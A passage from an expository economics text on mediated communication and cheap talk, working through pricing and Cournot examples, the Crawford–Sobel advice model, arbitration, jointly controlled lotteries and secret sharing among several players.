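Obedience pulls the other way. Take an equilibrium that treats the two players alike, which loses nothing because the mediator can assign their roles at random. Let r₁ be the difference between what player 1 expects player 2 to do after hearing the recommendation and what player 2 does on average, and define r₂ in the same way. The obedience condition then implies

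φ · Cov(t₁, Ā(t₁)) = ρ · (E[r₁²] − ρE[r₁r₂]).

E[r₁r₂] cannot exceed E[r₁²], and ρ is below 1, so the right side is positive unless r₁ is always zero and the players learn nothing. A firm with high costs charges more, and a rival who learns anything about this charges more too. Any information passed between them therefore makes high costs go with high rival prices on average, which is incompatible with truthful reporting.

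Attaching payments to the reports would not help, because a payment is also worth the same to every type, so it cancels too. The theorem extends to some non-quadratic payoffs, as long as every type's best action rises with A at the same constant rate and a player's own action changes the value of A in the same way for every type.

### When a mediator can help

When each firm's demand is private, both signs are positive. A firm with strong demand charges more and, because its markup is larger, gains more from a high rival price. Every firm still wants its rival to charge more, so all are tempted to claim strong demand. The mediator must give firms with weak demand enough information to make honesty worthwhile. The firm with the weakest demand is the easiest to satisfy, because its markup is small and it gains the least from a high rival price.

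The second theorem states how weak that demand has to be. Let M be the amount that a player of average type would gain, without communication, from a unit increase in A, and let t* be the lowest type if φ and M have the same sign and the highest type if they do not. When the signs of φ and ρφ + ψ do not conflict, an informative communication equilibrium exists exactly when

|μ − t*| > |M| / [ρ|φ| / (2(1 − ρ(n − 1))) + |ρφ + ψ|].

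In the pricing example with D = 1, the average markup is 4/3 and M is a quarter of that, or 1/3. The two terms in the denominator are 1/6 and 1/4, so the mean must exceed the lowest type by more than 0.8. The difference is 1, so a mediator can help. With D = 2, the average markup doubles to 8/3 and the threshold doubles to 1.6, so no mediator can help.

The same comparison applies to the firm with the weakest demand. With D = 1, its markup is 1/3, so it loses 1/12 when the rival's expected price falls by one unit. The information that comes with such a fall is worth at most 1/6 per unit, so it can outweigh the loss. With D = 2, the markup is 5/3 and the loss is 5/12, which is more than the information can be worth.

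Dai and Merotto prove that the condition is sufficient by constructing a mechanism with a cutoff and two public messages, blue and red. If any report is above the cutoff, the mediator sends red. If all are below it, the mediator sends blue, but may sometimes send red instead. In the example with D = 1, this exception is unnecessary, and a cutoff of about 0.24 works.

| Report | Message | Rival's expected price |
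|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Blue, 12 per cent of the time | 4.16 |
| **Low** | Red, 88 per cent of the time | 5.45 |
| **Low, on average** | | 5.30 |
| **High** | Always red | 5.34 |

A firm that reports low learns from the message whether its rival's demand is weak. A firm that reports high learns nothing, but its rival charges about 0.04 more on average. For a firm whose shock is 0.24, the information and the higher rival price are each worth about 0.0055. Firms with weaker demand care less about the rival's price, so they report low, and the others report high.

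This mechanism fails when D = 2. The proof that every other mechanism fails too compares two limits on how much prices can vary. Any informative scheme raises the covariance between a firm's price and its own demand. When that increase is small, firms will report honestly only if the variance of the firm's price rises by at least 5.33 times as much, since the information value is half the variance of the recommendations. But they will follow the recommendations only if the variance rises by at most 3.33 times as much, because they respond only to what they learn about each other and their demands are independent. More communication widens the gap. When D = 1, honest reporting requires a multiple of only 2.67, which is low enough for a mediator to work.

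In this pricing model, the threshold also rises if costs fall, if firms respond more strongly to each other's prices, or if more firms enter the market. Firms with access to the mediator face a higher threshold when some firms lack access than when every firm takes part.

### Who gains, and how much

In the advice game, the receiver's best mediator leaves type B worse off than no communication would. This cannot happen in Dai and Merotto's games, where every type of every player does at least as well in any communication equilibrium as without communication. If one type of a player strictly gains, all of that player's types strictly gain.

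In the proof, a player ignores their own type, picks a report at random from the prior and then responds as well as possible to the recommendation. Averaged over these random reports, the others' expected action is the same as without communication, because obedience fixes the average. V is convex in A, so a player who can respond to a varying expectation does at least as well as one who faces its average, and information can only raise the player's payoff. Honest reporting must do at least as well as random reporting, and so at least as well as no communication.

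The gains can still be very small. In the example with D = 1, the cutoff mechanism raises a firm's average profit by about 0.0017, or 0.16 per cent. The threshold depends on the most extreme possible type, however unlikely that type is. Adding a few very rare types can therefore make an informative equilibrium possible where none existed, but Dai and Merotto prove that the resulting changes in behaviour and total payoffs shrink to zero as those types become rarer.

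The guarantee that nobody loses also requires the others' actions to enter payoffs linearly. In one of Dai and Merotto's counterexamples, two players have types between −1 and 1, and each player's payoff falls by the square of the other's action. If a mediator in effect tells each player whether the other's type is positive, both have an incentive to report honestly and obey. But each player's actions then vary more, which harms the other player. Compared with silence, the payoff of a player of type t changes by |t|/6 − 17/72, which is negative for every type.

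In the pricing model, any informative equilibrium leaves average prices unchanged but makes each firm's price follow its demand more closely. Profits and total surplus rise, while consumer surplus falls.

### Sharing types before they are known

A firm might sign up to a data service before it knows what its demand will be. Much of the older research on competing firms assumes this timing, including Raith's *A General Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1993), which brings together many earlier models of firms with private information about demand or costs.

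Dai and Merotto consider a version in which players decide, before learning their types, whether to give the mediator direct access to those types. Players who refuse receive no information. The highest total payoff then equals what a mediator who already knows the types could achieve, as in Bayes correlated equilibrium. A mediator who has to ask players for their types achieves strictly less, unless even a fully informed mediator could do no better than stay silent.

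In the pricing example with private demand, the best arrangement is to reveal both types to both firms. This raises a firm's average profit by about 0.035, which is 3.3 per cent when D = 1 and about twenty times the gain from the cutoff mechanism. Full disclosure is not a communication equilibrium, however, because a firm learns the same amount whatever it reports, so only the manipulation value influences its report. Other communication equilibria may do better than the cutoff mechanism, and finding the best one is an open problem. When D = 2, each firm still gains 0.035 if the firms agree beforehand to share their types, but gains nothing if they are asked for them later.

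Two markets can have identical prices and still differ in whether a mediator can help. With D = 2 and C = 2, firms charge the same prices as with D = 1 and C = 4, and they would gain just as much from agreeing to share types beforehand. But each firm's markup is larger by 2, which raises the threshold from 0.8 to 2, so a mediator who has to ask firms for their types can achieve nothing.

When costs are private instead, even a mediator who knows the types cannot raise the firms' total profit above its level under silence. Dai and Merotto also consider product quality, which raises both demand and cost. Let w be the share of the type that affects demand, with the rest affecting cost. With two firms and the same responsiveness to each other's prices as before, information does not help the firms as a group if w is at most 1/11. If w is between 1/11 and 1/3, they would gain from agreeing to share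 their information before they learn it, but no mediator can elicit it once they know it. If w is at least 1/3, a mediator can help when the extreme type is far enough from the mean.

### Announcing types in public

Firms without a mediator could make simultaneous public announcements before setting their prices. If the signs of φ and ρφ + ψ conflict, such cheap talk is useless, like everything else. Otherwise it can be informative under a condition of the same form as the mediator's, but with the first term in the denominator replaced by

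ρ³(n − 1)|φ| / (2(1 + ρ)(1 − ρ(n − 1))).

In the pricing example this term is 1/120, compared with 1/6 for a mediator. The table shows how far the mean must lie above the lowest type in each market, and the actual distance is always 1.

| Market | With a mediator | With public announcements |
|---|---|---|
| **D = 1, C = 4** | 0.8 | 1.29 |
| **D = 2, C = 4** | 1.6 | 2.58 |
| **D = 2, C = 2** | 2 | 3.23 |

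A firm's announcement affects what its rival does but not what the firm hears from its rival, so a firm cannot be rewarded for admitting weak demand. If demand is high enough that no firm ever prices below cost, every firm prefers whichever announcement makes its rivals charge the most, and public talk in this market conveys no information.

### Firms that choose quantities

Earlier work on this problem mostly studied Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce. Each firm wants its rivals to produce less, so it is tempted to exaggerate its efficiency. Ziv (1993), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, proved that firms able to send misleading information will always do so, and proposed a costly mechanism to make them honest.

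Goltsman and Pavlov (2014), in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*, showed that a mediator can solve the problem without any such cost. In their opening example, two firms sell the same good at a price of 3 minus total output. Each has a unit cost of 0 or 2 and a limited capacity. Suppose capacity is 0.9 and each firm has low costs with probability 3/4. A low-cost firm always produces 0.9. A high-cost firm produces 1/3 if it knows its rival also has high costs, and 0.05 if it knows its rival has low costs.

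If the firms announced their costs to each other and believed what they heard, an honest high-cost firm would expect a profit of about 0.030. By claiming low costs, it could get a high-cost rival to produce only 0.05 and raise its own expected profit to 0.058. Goltsman and Pavlov's mediator instead collects the reports privately and makes an announcement only if both firms report high costs. When both firms are honest, they learn enough to produce the same quantities as under full disclosure. But a high-cost firm that claims low costs hears no announcement and must choose its output without knowing whether its rival will produce 0.9 or 0.05. Its expected profit from lying falls to 0.024, less than the 0.030 it expects from honesty. A low-cost firm doesn't need the information because it always produces at capacity.

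In their general model, Goltsman and Pavlov prove that public cheap talk conveys no information if it lasts any fixed number of rounds. They assume that every type of firm always produces something, that the firms' costs are independent, and that a firm's price falls linearly with its rival's output, at a rate that doesn't depend on its own output. Talk can be informative when these assumptions don't hold. For example, a firm whose costs are too high for it to produce has no reason to pretend otherwise, so a firm that can produce can credibly say so.

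A mediator who announces whether the lower of the two reported costs exceeds a threshold can still help if the range of possible costs is wide enough. If the price is K minus total output and unit costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to some maximum, this works if and only if the maximum is above 2K/3. As in the pricing games, no type of either firm then does worse than it would without communication. This mechanism is not always the best. When Goltsman and Pavlov computed the most profitable mechanisms for two cost types, any that conveyed information used random, private messages and gave both types some information.

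Goltsman and Pavlov expected their results to carry over to price competition, under suitably adjusted assumptions, with a mediator who announces whether the higher of the two reports exceeds a threshold. Dai and Merotto's cutoff mechanism for private demand has this form, but their first theorem rules out every mechanism for private costs. Cournot and price competition differ in which firms gain most from influencing a rival. In Cournot competition, a low-cost firm wants to produce more and also gains more from a cut in its rival's output, because it sells more units at the higher price. In price competition, a high-cost firm wants to charge more but gains least from a high rival price.

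Both papers rely on types being independent. Goltsman and Pavlov point out that if firms instead had separate clues about a shared cost, a firm might prefer to appear to have high costs, because a rival that believed it would raise its estimate of its own costs and might produce less. They leave that case open. Dai and Merotto's exact threshold also requires linear best responses and an information value that does not depend on the player's true type. Unlike their mediator, a real pricing service may have its own information, check firms' reports or set their prices.

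## Comparing a mediator with conversation when one side is informed

When one player has all the private information and the other makes all the decisions, as in the advice game, we can work out how much a mediator adds to plain conversation. Economists have mostly done this using Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model.

A sender knows the state θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A receiver chooses an action y without knowing θ. The receiver loses (y − θ)², so they want the action to match the state. The sender loses (y − θ − b)², so they want the action to exceed the state by b, a positive bias that both players know. For example, the sender might be a division head who knows how much money a project needs and always wants somewhat more.

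With quadratic losses, the receiver's best action is the average of the states still possible, weighted by their probabilities. A receiver who hears nothing chooses 1/2 and expects to lose 1/12, or 0.0833, which is the variance of the state.

### One round of talk

A receiver who believed exact reports would invite the sender to exaggerate by b. The sender can still say credibly roughly where the state lies. Suppose the sender names one of several intervals and the receiver plays its midpoint. At the boundary t between two neighbouring intervals, the sender must be indifferent between naming one and naming the other, so the sender's ideal action t + b must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower interval has length m and the upper one has length n, the midpoints are t − m/2 and t + n/2, and the point halfway between them is t + (n − m)/4. Hence

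n = m + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, so high claims are vaguer than low ones. With j intervals whose lengths add up to 1, the first has length 1/j − 2b(j − 1). This is positive only if b is below 1/(2j(j − 1)), so two intervals require a bias below 1/4, three a bias below 1/12, and four a bias below 1/24. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of the one-round game has this form. The receiver's expected loss is

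1/(12j²) + b²(j² − 1)/3,

where the first term is the loss from j equal intervals and the second is the cost of their being unequal. Both players expect to do best with as many intervals as the bias allows.

If b is 0.2, the sender can tell the receiver only whether the state is below or above 0.1. The receiver plays 0.05 or 0.55 and expects to lose 0.0608.

### The best mediator

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues showed in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009) that the best mediator in this model reduces the receiver's expected loss to b(1 − b)/3 for any bias b up to 1/2. For a larger bias, no mediator can help.

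The proof combines obedience with truth-telling. Let L be the receiver's expected loss and V the variance of the action. An obedient receiver plays the average state given the advice, so the variance of the state, 1/12, is the sum of V, the part explained by the advice, and L, the part that remains. Obedience also implies that the action averages 1/2 and that θy has the same average as y², which is V + 1/4. The sender's average loss is L + b².

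Now let K(θ) be the sender's expected loss in state θ, and ȳ(θ) the average action that follows an honest report. For an honest sender, a small change in the report has no first-order effect on the loss, because the report was already the best one. K therefore changes with the state only through the sender's ideal action, at the rate 2(θ + b − ȳ(θ)). Adding up these changes from state 0 and averaging over all states gives an average loss of

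K(0) + 2 × the average of (1 − θ)(θ + b − y) = K(0) + b − 2L,

where the right-hand side follows from the two averages that obedience fixes. Setting this equal to L + b² gives

L = [b(1 − b) + K(0)]/3.

The receiver's expected loss, L, therefore depends only on the bias, b, and on how well the sender does in state 0. K(0) cannot be negative, so L is at least b(1 − b)/3. It equals this bound exactly when the sender is certain to get their ideal action, b, in state 0. By the revelation principle, the formula also holds for every equilibrium with talk. In the one-round equilibrium for b = 0.2, the action in state 0 is 0.05 instead of the sender's ideal 0.2, so K(0) is 0.0225. The receiver's expected loss is higher than with the best mediator by a third of K(0), or 0.0075.

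For b = 0.2, the following rule reaches the bound. If the sender reports a state below 0.2, the mediator recommends 0.2. If the sender reports a higher state, the mediator recommends 0.6 with probability 15/16 and 0.2 with probability 1/16.

A receiver who hears "0.6" knows that the state is between 0.2 and 1, a range that averages 0.6. There is a 0.2 probability that the state is low and the mediator says "0.2", and a 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.05 probability that the state is high and the mediator says "0.2". Low states average 0.1 and high states 0.6, so the average state after "0.2" is (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.6)/0.25 = 0.2, and the receiver obeys. In state 0.2 the sender wants 0.4, halfway between the two actions. The sender prefers 0.2 in lower states and 0.6 in higher ones, and so never gains by lying. The receiver's expected loss is 0.0533, compared with 0.0608 after one round of talk and 0.0833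 with no communication.

A rule of the same kind works for any bias b between 1/8 and 1/2. The dividing line is at (1 − 2b)/3, the actions are b and (2 − b)/3, and the mediator recommends the lower action after a high report with probability (8b − 1)/(8(1 + b)). This probability rises from 0 at b = 1/8 towards 1/4 at b = 1/2. For smaller biases, the mediator distinguishes more than two intervals.

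The mediator has to randomise to be useful. Goltsman and colleagues point out that a mediator who only passed on or held back parts of the report would not help, because the sender could do the same alone.

In the advice game, the best mediator for the receiver was not the best for the sender. Here the two average losses always differ by b², so before the sender learns the state, anything that helps the receiver helps the sender equally. Once the sender knows the state, the two players may disagree. For example, in state 0.3, a sender with a bias of 0.2 wants the receiver to choose 0.5, which the receiver would do without any communication.

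### Why it helps to lose messages

An unreliable postal service could do the mediator's job in this example. Suppose the sender writes to the receiver only when the state is above 0.2, and one letter in 16 gets lost. The receiver plays 0.6 if a letter arrives. If none arrives, the receiver can't tell whether the state is low or the letter was lost, and plays 0.2.

Blume and colleagues had already proposed this arrangement as a model of noisy communication, and Goltsman and colleagues proved that it is optimal. Without lost letters, silence would mean that the state was below 0.2, and the receiver would respond with 0.1. The sender would find this too low in many of those states and would write anyway, until the sender stayed silent only in states below 0.1. Lost letters raise the response to silence to 0.2, which is closer to what the sender wants in low states, so the sender stays silent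 more often and the two groups of states become closer in size.

Blume and colleagues split the effect of noise into three parts. In this example, the better division of states would by itself reduce the receiver's loss from 0.0608 to 0.0433. Errors would add 0.0025 even if the receiver could recognise them. Because the receiver cannot, the loss rises by another 0.0075, to 0.0533.

When the bias is 0.1, one error in 126 messages is enough to allow a third interval. Two boundaries, at 0.04 and 0.32, replace the single one at 0.3, and the receiver's loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.03. When the bias is between 1/4 and 1/2, direct talk conveys nothing, but any amount of noise short of certain error makes some communication possible. The players also don't need to adjust the channel to their bias. If reliability varies continuously across messages over a wide enough range, they can get as close as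 they like to the mediator's result by choosing which messages to use.

### How much one round of talk loses

The formula for L also gives the exact gap between a mediator and the best one-round equilibrium. With j intervals, the receiver's lowest action is 1/(2j) − b(j − 1), which misses the sender's ideal action in state 0 by 1/(2j) − jb. One third of the square of this is

(2j²b − 1)²/(12j²).

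Jain and Roy (2026) derived this formula in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* and described its graph as a row of scallops, one for each number of intervals. The gap is zero when b is 1/(2j²) (1/2, 1/8, 1/18 and so on). At a bias of 1/8, the sender divides the states at 1/4 and, in the lowest state, gets an action of exactly 1/8. A mediator doesn't help at this bias, but does at slightly higher and slightly lower ones. The gap is largest at a bias of 1/4, where talk conveys no information and the receiver loses 0.0208 more than with the best mediator.

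Jain and Roy use these curves to study a company headquarters that can commission a public forecast of demand. A regional manager wants more capacity than headquarters does, especially when demand is strong, so the forecast changes the bias with which the manager later gives advice. The forecast cannot change the average bias, but the mediated loss b(1 − b)/3 rises more and more slowly as b grows, so the expected loss is smaller when the bias varies than when it always equals its average. With a mediator, headquarters should therefore reveal as much about demand as it can. If the manager talks to headquarters directly, the best forecast is often deliberately vague, because it never leaves the manager at a bias where one interval is about to disappear. In one example, the best forecast has two possible results, and the manager can distinguish four intervals after one and two after the other,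 but never three.

### A second round and a lottery

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2004 that even without a mediator or noise, the players can do better than they would with one round of talk. They need a second round and a lottery that neither of them can manipulate.

Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns had devised such a lottery, called a jointly controlled lottery, in the 1960s. In the simplest case, described by Forges, both players say "1" or "2" at the same moment, each choosing at random with equal probability. The numbers match half the time, even if one player picks in some other way, as long as the other picks at random. For other odds, the players can use more numbers. For instance, each can name a number from 1 to 9, and they add the two and subtract 9 if the sum is above 9. The result is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 9.

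If the bias is 0.1, the conversation runs as follows.

1. The sender says whether the state is above or below 0.2. At the same moment, both players name their numbers for the lottery.
2. If the state is below 0.2, the receiver plays 0.1.
3. If the state is above 0.2, the lottery ends the conversation with probability 4/9, and the receiver plays 0.6.
4. Otherwise the sender adds whether the state is above or below 0.4, and the receiver plays 0.7 or 0.3.

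In state 0.2 the sender wants 0.3. Saying "below" leads to 0.1, with a loss of 0.04. Saying "above" leads to 0.3 with probability 5/9, with no loss, and otherwise to 0.6, with a loss of 0.09. The expected loss from "above" is 4/9 × 0.09 = 0.04, so the sender is indifferent. The risk of getting 0.6 deters the sender from saying "above" in states below 0.2. If the conversation always continued, the sender would say it in some of them to get 0.3.

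The sender must speak before knowing the lottery's outcome. If the lottery ends the conversation, the receiver ignores anything the sender says afterwards, so the sender has no reason to say anything informative then.

In state 0 the action is 0.1, the sender's ideal, so the formula for L implies that no mediator can do better. The receiver's expected loss is 0.03, the same as with the right amount of noise. The lottery in Krishna and Morgan's conversation depends on the sender's dislike of risk, but Blume and colleagues showed that noise can help even when losses are proportional to the distance from the ideal action.

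### Why talk with a deadline falls short above 1/8

Krishna and Morgan's construction works this way for every bias up to 1/8. Goltsman and colleagues proved that for biases between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a fixed maximum number of rounds can match the best mediator.

To match the mediator, a conversation would have to lead to the action b for certain in state 0. Any alternative that could tempt the sender has a higher average action than b, so it becomes more attractive as the state rises. So if some state leads to b for certain, all lower states do too. Goltsman and colleagues show that, in talk with a deadline, the states that lead to b for certain must be those from 0 to 2b, whose average is b.

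In a state just below 2b, the sender wants an action of almost 3b but gets b, which is almost 2b too low. By talking as though the state were higher, the sender could always get an action between 2b and (1 + 2b)/2, the average of the states above 2b. Any action in that range is at most b or 1/2 − 2b away from 3b, whichever is greater. If b is above 1/8, both distances are less than 2b, so the sender would lie.

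With a bias of 0.2, the states below 0.4 would all have to lead to 0.2. In a state just below 0.4, the sender wants almost 0.6 and could get something between 0.4 and 0.7 by pretending that the state was higher. The mediator avoids this problem by sometimes recommending 0.2 in high states too. The states that lead to this recommendation then average 0.2, even though only those below 0.2 always lead to it. A jointly controlled lottery can end a conversation, but the receiver still knows that the sender has just said "high".

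Talk can still recover part of the difference. For biases between 1/8 and 1/√8 (about 0.354), Krishna and Morgan found a second kind of conversation, in which the sender first says whether the state is somewhere in the middle. With a bias of 0.2, the middle can be the states between about 0.14 and 0.965, and the receiver plays 0.55 if the sender says the state is there. If the state is at either end, a lottery stops the conversation about 43 per cent of the time and the receiver plays 0.25. Otherwise the sender says which end it is, and the receiver plays 0.07 or 0.98. The receiver's expected loss is about 0.0569, roughly halfway between the losses with one round of talk and with the best mediator.

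Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, found that more rounds reduce the loss further. They studied conversations in which, at every stage, one of the sender's two messages ends the talk, as does one of the lottery's two results. For biases between 1/8 and 1/√8, the best conversation of this kind with one more round always has a smaller loss than the best shorter one.

The formula for L shows how later rounds help. In the conversation above, the sender in state 0 sometimes gets an action of 0.07, well below the ideal 0.2. An extra round lets the sender divide the high end more finely, so waiting leads to lower actions in the states at the bottom of that end. In some of these states the sender now prefers to say "middle" at once, which raises the action for the middle. The middle becomes less attractive in low states, so more of them stay at the low end. This raises the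 low end's average, and the sender in state 0 gets an action closer to 0.2.

Conversations of this kind convey nothing when the bias b is above 1/√8. As b approaches that value, the middle expands to cover almost every state. The lottery must then stop the conversation with probability 4b²/(1 − 4b²) to make the sender indifferent at both ends, and this probability would exceed 1 if b were above 1/√8.

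Goltsman and colleagues expected their negative result to hold for conversations with no fixed last round too, but could not prove it. Chen and colleagues have results only for their own class of conversations, and they give examples of equilibria outside it. For biases between 1/√8 and 1/2, where a mediator helps, nobody has found a conversation that conveys any information.

### What changes if the advice is binding

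An arbitrator hears the sender's report and makes a decision that the receiver must carry out. The honesty condition still applies, but the obedience condition is no longer needed.

Goltsman and colleagues proved that for biases b up to 1/2, the best arbitrator for the receiver gives the sender their ideal action up to a ceiling of 1 − b. The receiver could get the same result by letting the sender choose any action up to that ceiling. With a bias of 0.2, the sender gets θ + 0.2 in states up to 0.6, and 0.8 in higher states. The receiver's expected loss is b² − 4b³/3, or 0.0293, little more than half the loss with the best mediator. The sender gains even more, with an expected loss of 0.0213 instead of 0.0933. No mediator can achieve this, because a receiver advised to play 0.5 would realise that the state was 0.3 and play that instead.

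Unlike the mediator, the arbitrator does not randomise. Suppose the arbitrator tried to lower the average action by a small amount δ in the states from 0 to s. The receiver would gain less than 2bδs. But the sender would be tempted to exaggerate, and the arbitrator could prevent this only by making the response to higher reports more random. The extra randomness would affect every higher state too, and would reduce the receiver's payoff by at least (2 − s)δs. This loss is greater than the gain whenever b is at most 1/2.

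The table gives the receiver's expected loss at several levels of bias. With no communication it is always 0.0833.

| Bias | One round of talk | Krishna and Morgan's two rounds | Best mediator | Best arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0023 |
| **0.1** | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0300 | 0.0087 |
| **0.2** | 0.0608 | 0.0569 | 0.0533 | 0.0293 |
| **0.25** | 0.0833 | 0.0697 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
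| **0.4** | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 0.0747 |

The receiver gains far more from a binding agreement than from a mediator when the bias is small, but neither helps much when the bias is large.

### Conversations without a deadline

In other games with one informed player, the best conversation may have no fixed last round. Forges constructed an example in 1990 with a job candidate and an employer, where the candidate's type is a taste for certain kinds of work, not ability. Every type of candidate does much better by talking with no deadline than in any conversation with a fixed maximum length. The conversation ends after finitely many rounds, but nobody can say beforehand how many. Even so, a mediator can achieve payoffs in this game that the players cannot reach through conversation of any length, unless they receive suitable private signals before they talk.

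Aumann and Sergiu Hart described in 2003 everything that long cheap talk can achieve when one player is informed and there are finitely many types and actions. At any moment, a conversation has a position consisting of the receiver's belief about the sender's type, the payoff that each type of sender expects, and the payoff that the receiver expects. Two kinds of step can change the position:

- The sender reveals something. The receiver's belief changes, but each type of sender expects the same payoff as before, since otherwise they would have sent a different message.
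- The players hold a jointly controlled lottery. Expected payoffs change, but the receiver's belief does not.

After either kind of step, the average of the possible new positions equals the old one. A process with these properties is called a dimartingale. Players can achieve given payoffs through long cheap talk exactly when some dimartingale starts at those payoffs and the prior, and converges to positions where the receiver can simply act on their current belief.

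A simplified example shows how such a process can have no deadline. Suppose a position consists only of the receiver's belief, as a percentage, and one payoff for the sender. Talk can stop only at (40, 0), (20, 2), (60, 3) or (80, 1). No two of these have the same belief or the same payoff, so no single step can have two of them as its possible outcomes. But the players can start at (40, 1) and take the following steps, each with two equally likely outcomes.

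| Position | Step | Talk stops at | Or continues from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(40, 1)** | Lottery | (40, 0) | (40, 2) |
| **(40, 2)** | Sender reveals something | (20, 2) | (60, 2) |
| **(60, 2)** | Lottery | (60, 3) | (60, 1) |
| **(60, 1)** | Sender reveals something | (80, 1) | (40, 1) |

The players are still talking after four steps with probability 1/16, and they are then back where they started. The conversation is certain to end eventually. But if the players fixed a last round, they might reach it at one of the four positions in the first column, where talk cannot stop. The previous step would then fail, and so would the one before it. Aumann and Hart found this geometric pattern and called it the "four frogs", and Forges showed that it can occur in a game.

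The characterisation is exact but hard to use. Arieli and colleagues note that it gives no algorithm for deciding whether a mediator would improve on long cheap talk in a given game. Chen and colleagues found that applying it to the Crawford–Sobel model was as hard as solving for all the conversations directly. The characterisation also assumes finitely many types and actions, so it does not cover that model.

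### Two actions or three

A simpler test is how many actions the receiver can choose from. Arieli and colleagues measure the value of mediation as the highest welfare players can reach with a mediator, divided by the highest they can reach through long cheap talk. They prove that if the receiver has only two actions, this ratio is 1 whether one measures welfare by the sender's payoff, the receiver's, or any positively weighted sum of the two.

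Suppose the receiver chooses between "yes" and "no", and every type of sender strictly prefers one of them. The sender will make whichever report gives their preferred action the best chance. All the types that want the same action therefore get it with the same probability, so the mediator can distinguish only between those that want "yes" and those that want "no". If the mediator's advice depends on the report, it is "yes" more often when the sender wants "yes". Since the receiver is willing to follow either recommendation, "yes" must be a best response to knowing that the sender wants "yes", and "no" to knowing that they want "no". Without the mediator, the sender could therefore say which action they want, and the receiver would take it. Every type would get its preferred action for certain, and the receiver would do at least as well as with the mediator.

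Arieli and colleagues show that a mediator can still raise the payoff of a third party who cares about both the state and the receiver's action, and by an arbitrarily large factor. They also give a three-action game in which the sender and the receiver both do better with a mediator than with conversation of any length.

### Senders who want the same thing in every state

Sometimes the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action. A seller, for example, usually wants to sell more, whatever the quality of the product. Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid proved that extra rounds of talk cannot raise the most that such a sender can get, so a mediator can be compared with a single round of talk. In *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, Corrao and Dai (2026) give an exact test for when a mediator helps this kind of sender.

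With direct talk, every message that the sender uses must bring the same payoff. With a mediator, different messages can bring the sender different payoffs, as long as the sender's expected payoff is the same for every report. If there are two states, and the receiver's belief that state 1 holds moves from the prior p to μ, giving the sender a payoff of v, truth-telling requires

E[(μ − p) · v] = 0.

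The sender's payoff must therefore be uncorrelated with the receiver's belief. If the payoff tended to be higher when the receiver thought state 1 was likely, the sender would always report state 1. A sender who could commit to revealing verified facts, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion, would not face this condition.

In Corrao and Dai's main example, a product suits either designers or gamers, and only the seller knows which. The potential buyers are two designers and one gamer. At the given price, the gamer buys if the chance that the product suits gamers is at least 1/3, and each designer buys if that chance is at most 2/3. The seller therefore sells three units if the chance is between 1/3 and 2/3, two if it is lower and one if it is higher.

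Suppose the chance is initially 1/5. The seller sells two units with direct talk or with no talk at all. An online platform can raise that number by sending all the buyers one of three possible messages.

| Seller reports | "For designers" | "Could be either" | "For gamers" | Expected sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Suits designers** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 7/3 |
| **Suits gamers** | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 7/3 |

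Everyone buys after the message "could be either", because the chance that the product suits gamers is then exactly 1/3. Only the gamer buys after the message "for gamers". The seller loses a sale when the platform sends this second message, but without it the seller would always claim that the product suited gamers. If the platform could check the product itself, it could drop this message and raise expected sales to 2.6.

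The same combination of beliefs is needed in general. A mediator helps the sender exactly when, in some direction from the prior, one belief gives the sender more than direct talk does and another, further out in the same direction, gives less. The nearer belief provides the gain, and the further one deters false reports. If the product had a 4/5 chance of suiting gamers, direct talk would sell one unit. If a shift of opinion towards designers raised sales above one, any larger shift in that direction would also keep them above one. The platform would then have no unfavourable belief with which to deter false reports, so it could not help.

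Corrao and Dai also prove that a mediator who relies on the sender's reports can match persuasion only if direct talk already does. So whenever commitment to verified facts would help the sender, the sender does worse with a mediator who can't verify them.

The sender bears that loss, and the receiver may benefit from it. Forges describes an example by Salamanca Lugo with two types of sender and four actions, in which the sender's payoff again does not depend on the type. The table shows the results when the sender chooses the best available arrangement.

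| Arrangement | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| **No communication** | 0 | 3.6 |
| **Direct talk** | 2 | 3.8 |
| **Mediator who has to ask** | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| **Persuasion with verified facts** | 2.8 | 3.8 |

The mediator must sometimes give the receiver revealing advice to keep the sender honest. A sender who can commit to verified facts reveals less because it doesn't need such advice to keep it honest.

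## Replacing the mediator when there are three or more players

When only two players talk, each hears everything the other says. In a larger group, players can send messages that only some of the others receive, and can compare what they have heard. This lets four or more players replace the mediator. Together they draw recommendations with the same probabilities the mediator would use, and each player learns only their own recommendation.

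Suppose two bystanders join the advice game. They don't know the sender's type and don't care what the receiver does. If A and B count as 0 and 1, and x, y and z count as 0, 1 and 2, the receiver's best mediator makes its recommendation by adding a random step to the reported type. The step is 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. The four players have to compute this sum without anyone knowing the step. A sender of type B who knew that the step was 1 would claim to be type A, and a receiver who knew the step could work out the type from the recommendation.

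### Splitting a secret into shares

In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret into shares. In this example, players keep only the remainder after dividing by 7, so 8 counts as 1. The sender, the receiver and the two bystanders are numbered from 1 to 4. A sender of type B, whose secret is 1, draws a random number from 0 to 6, say 3, and calculates 1 + 3j for each player j. Players 1 to 4 privately receive the shares 4, 0, 3 and 6, in that order.

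A player can't learn anything about the secret from a single share. The receiver's share is 0, but it would also be 0 if the secret were 0 and the sender had drawn 0, which was as likely as drawing 3. Any two players can find the secret by combining their shares, because two points determine the line. The bystanders' shares of 3 and 6 show that the line rises by 3 per player, so at j = 0 it equals 3 − 9 = −6, which counts as 1. To hide a secret from any group of k players, the sender uses a random polynomial of degree k instead of a line, and players then need k + 1 shares to recover it.

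Players can also calculate with secrets that none of them knows. Suppose they hold shares of one secret, and also shares of a step of 1 that lie on the line 1 + 2j. If each player adds their two shares, the results are shares of the secret plus 1.

| | Sender | Receiver | Bystander 3 | Bystander 4 |
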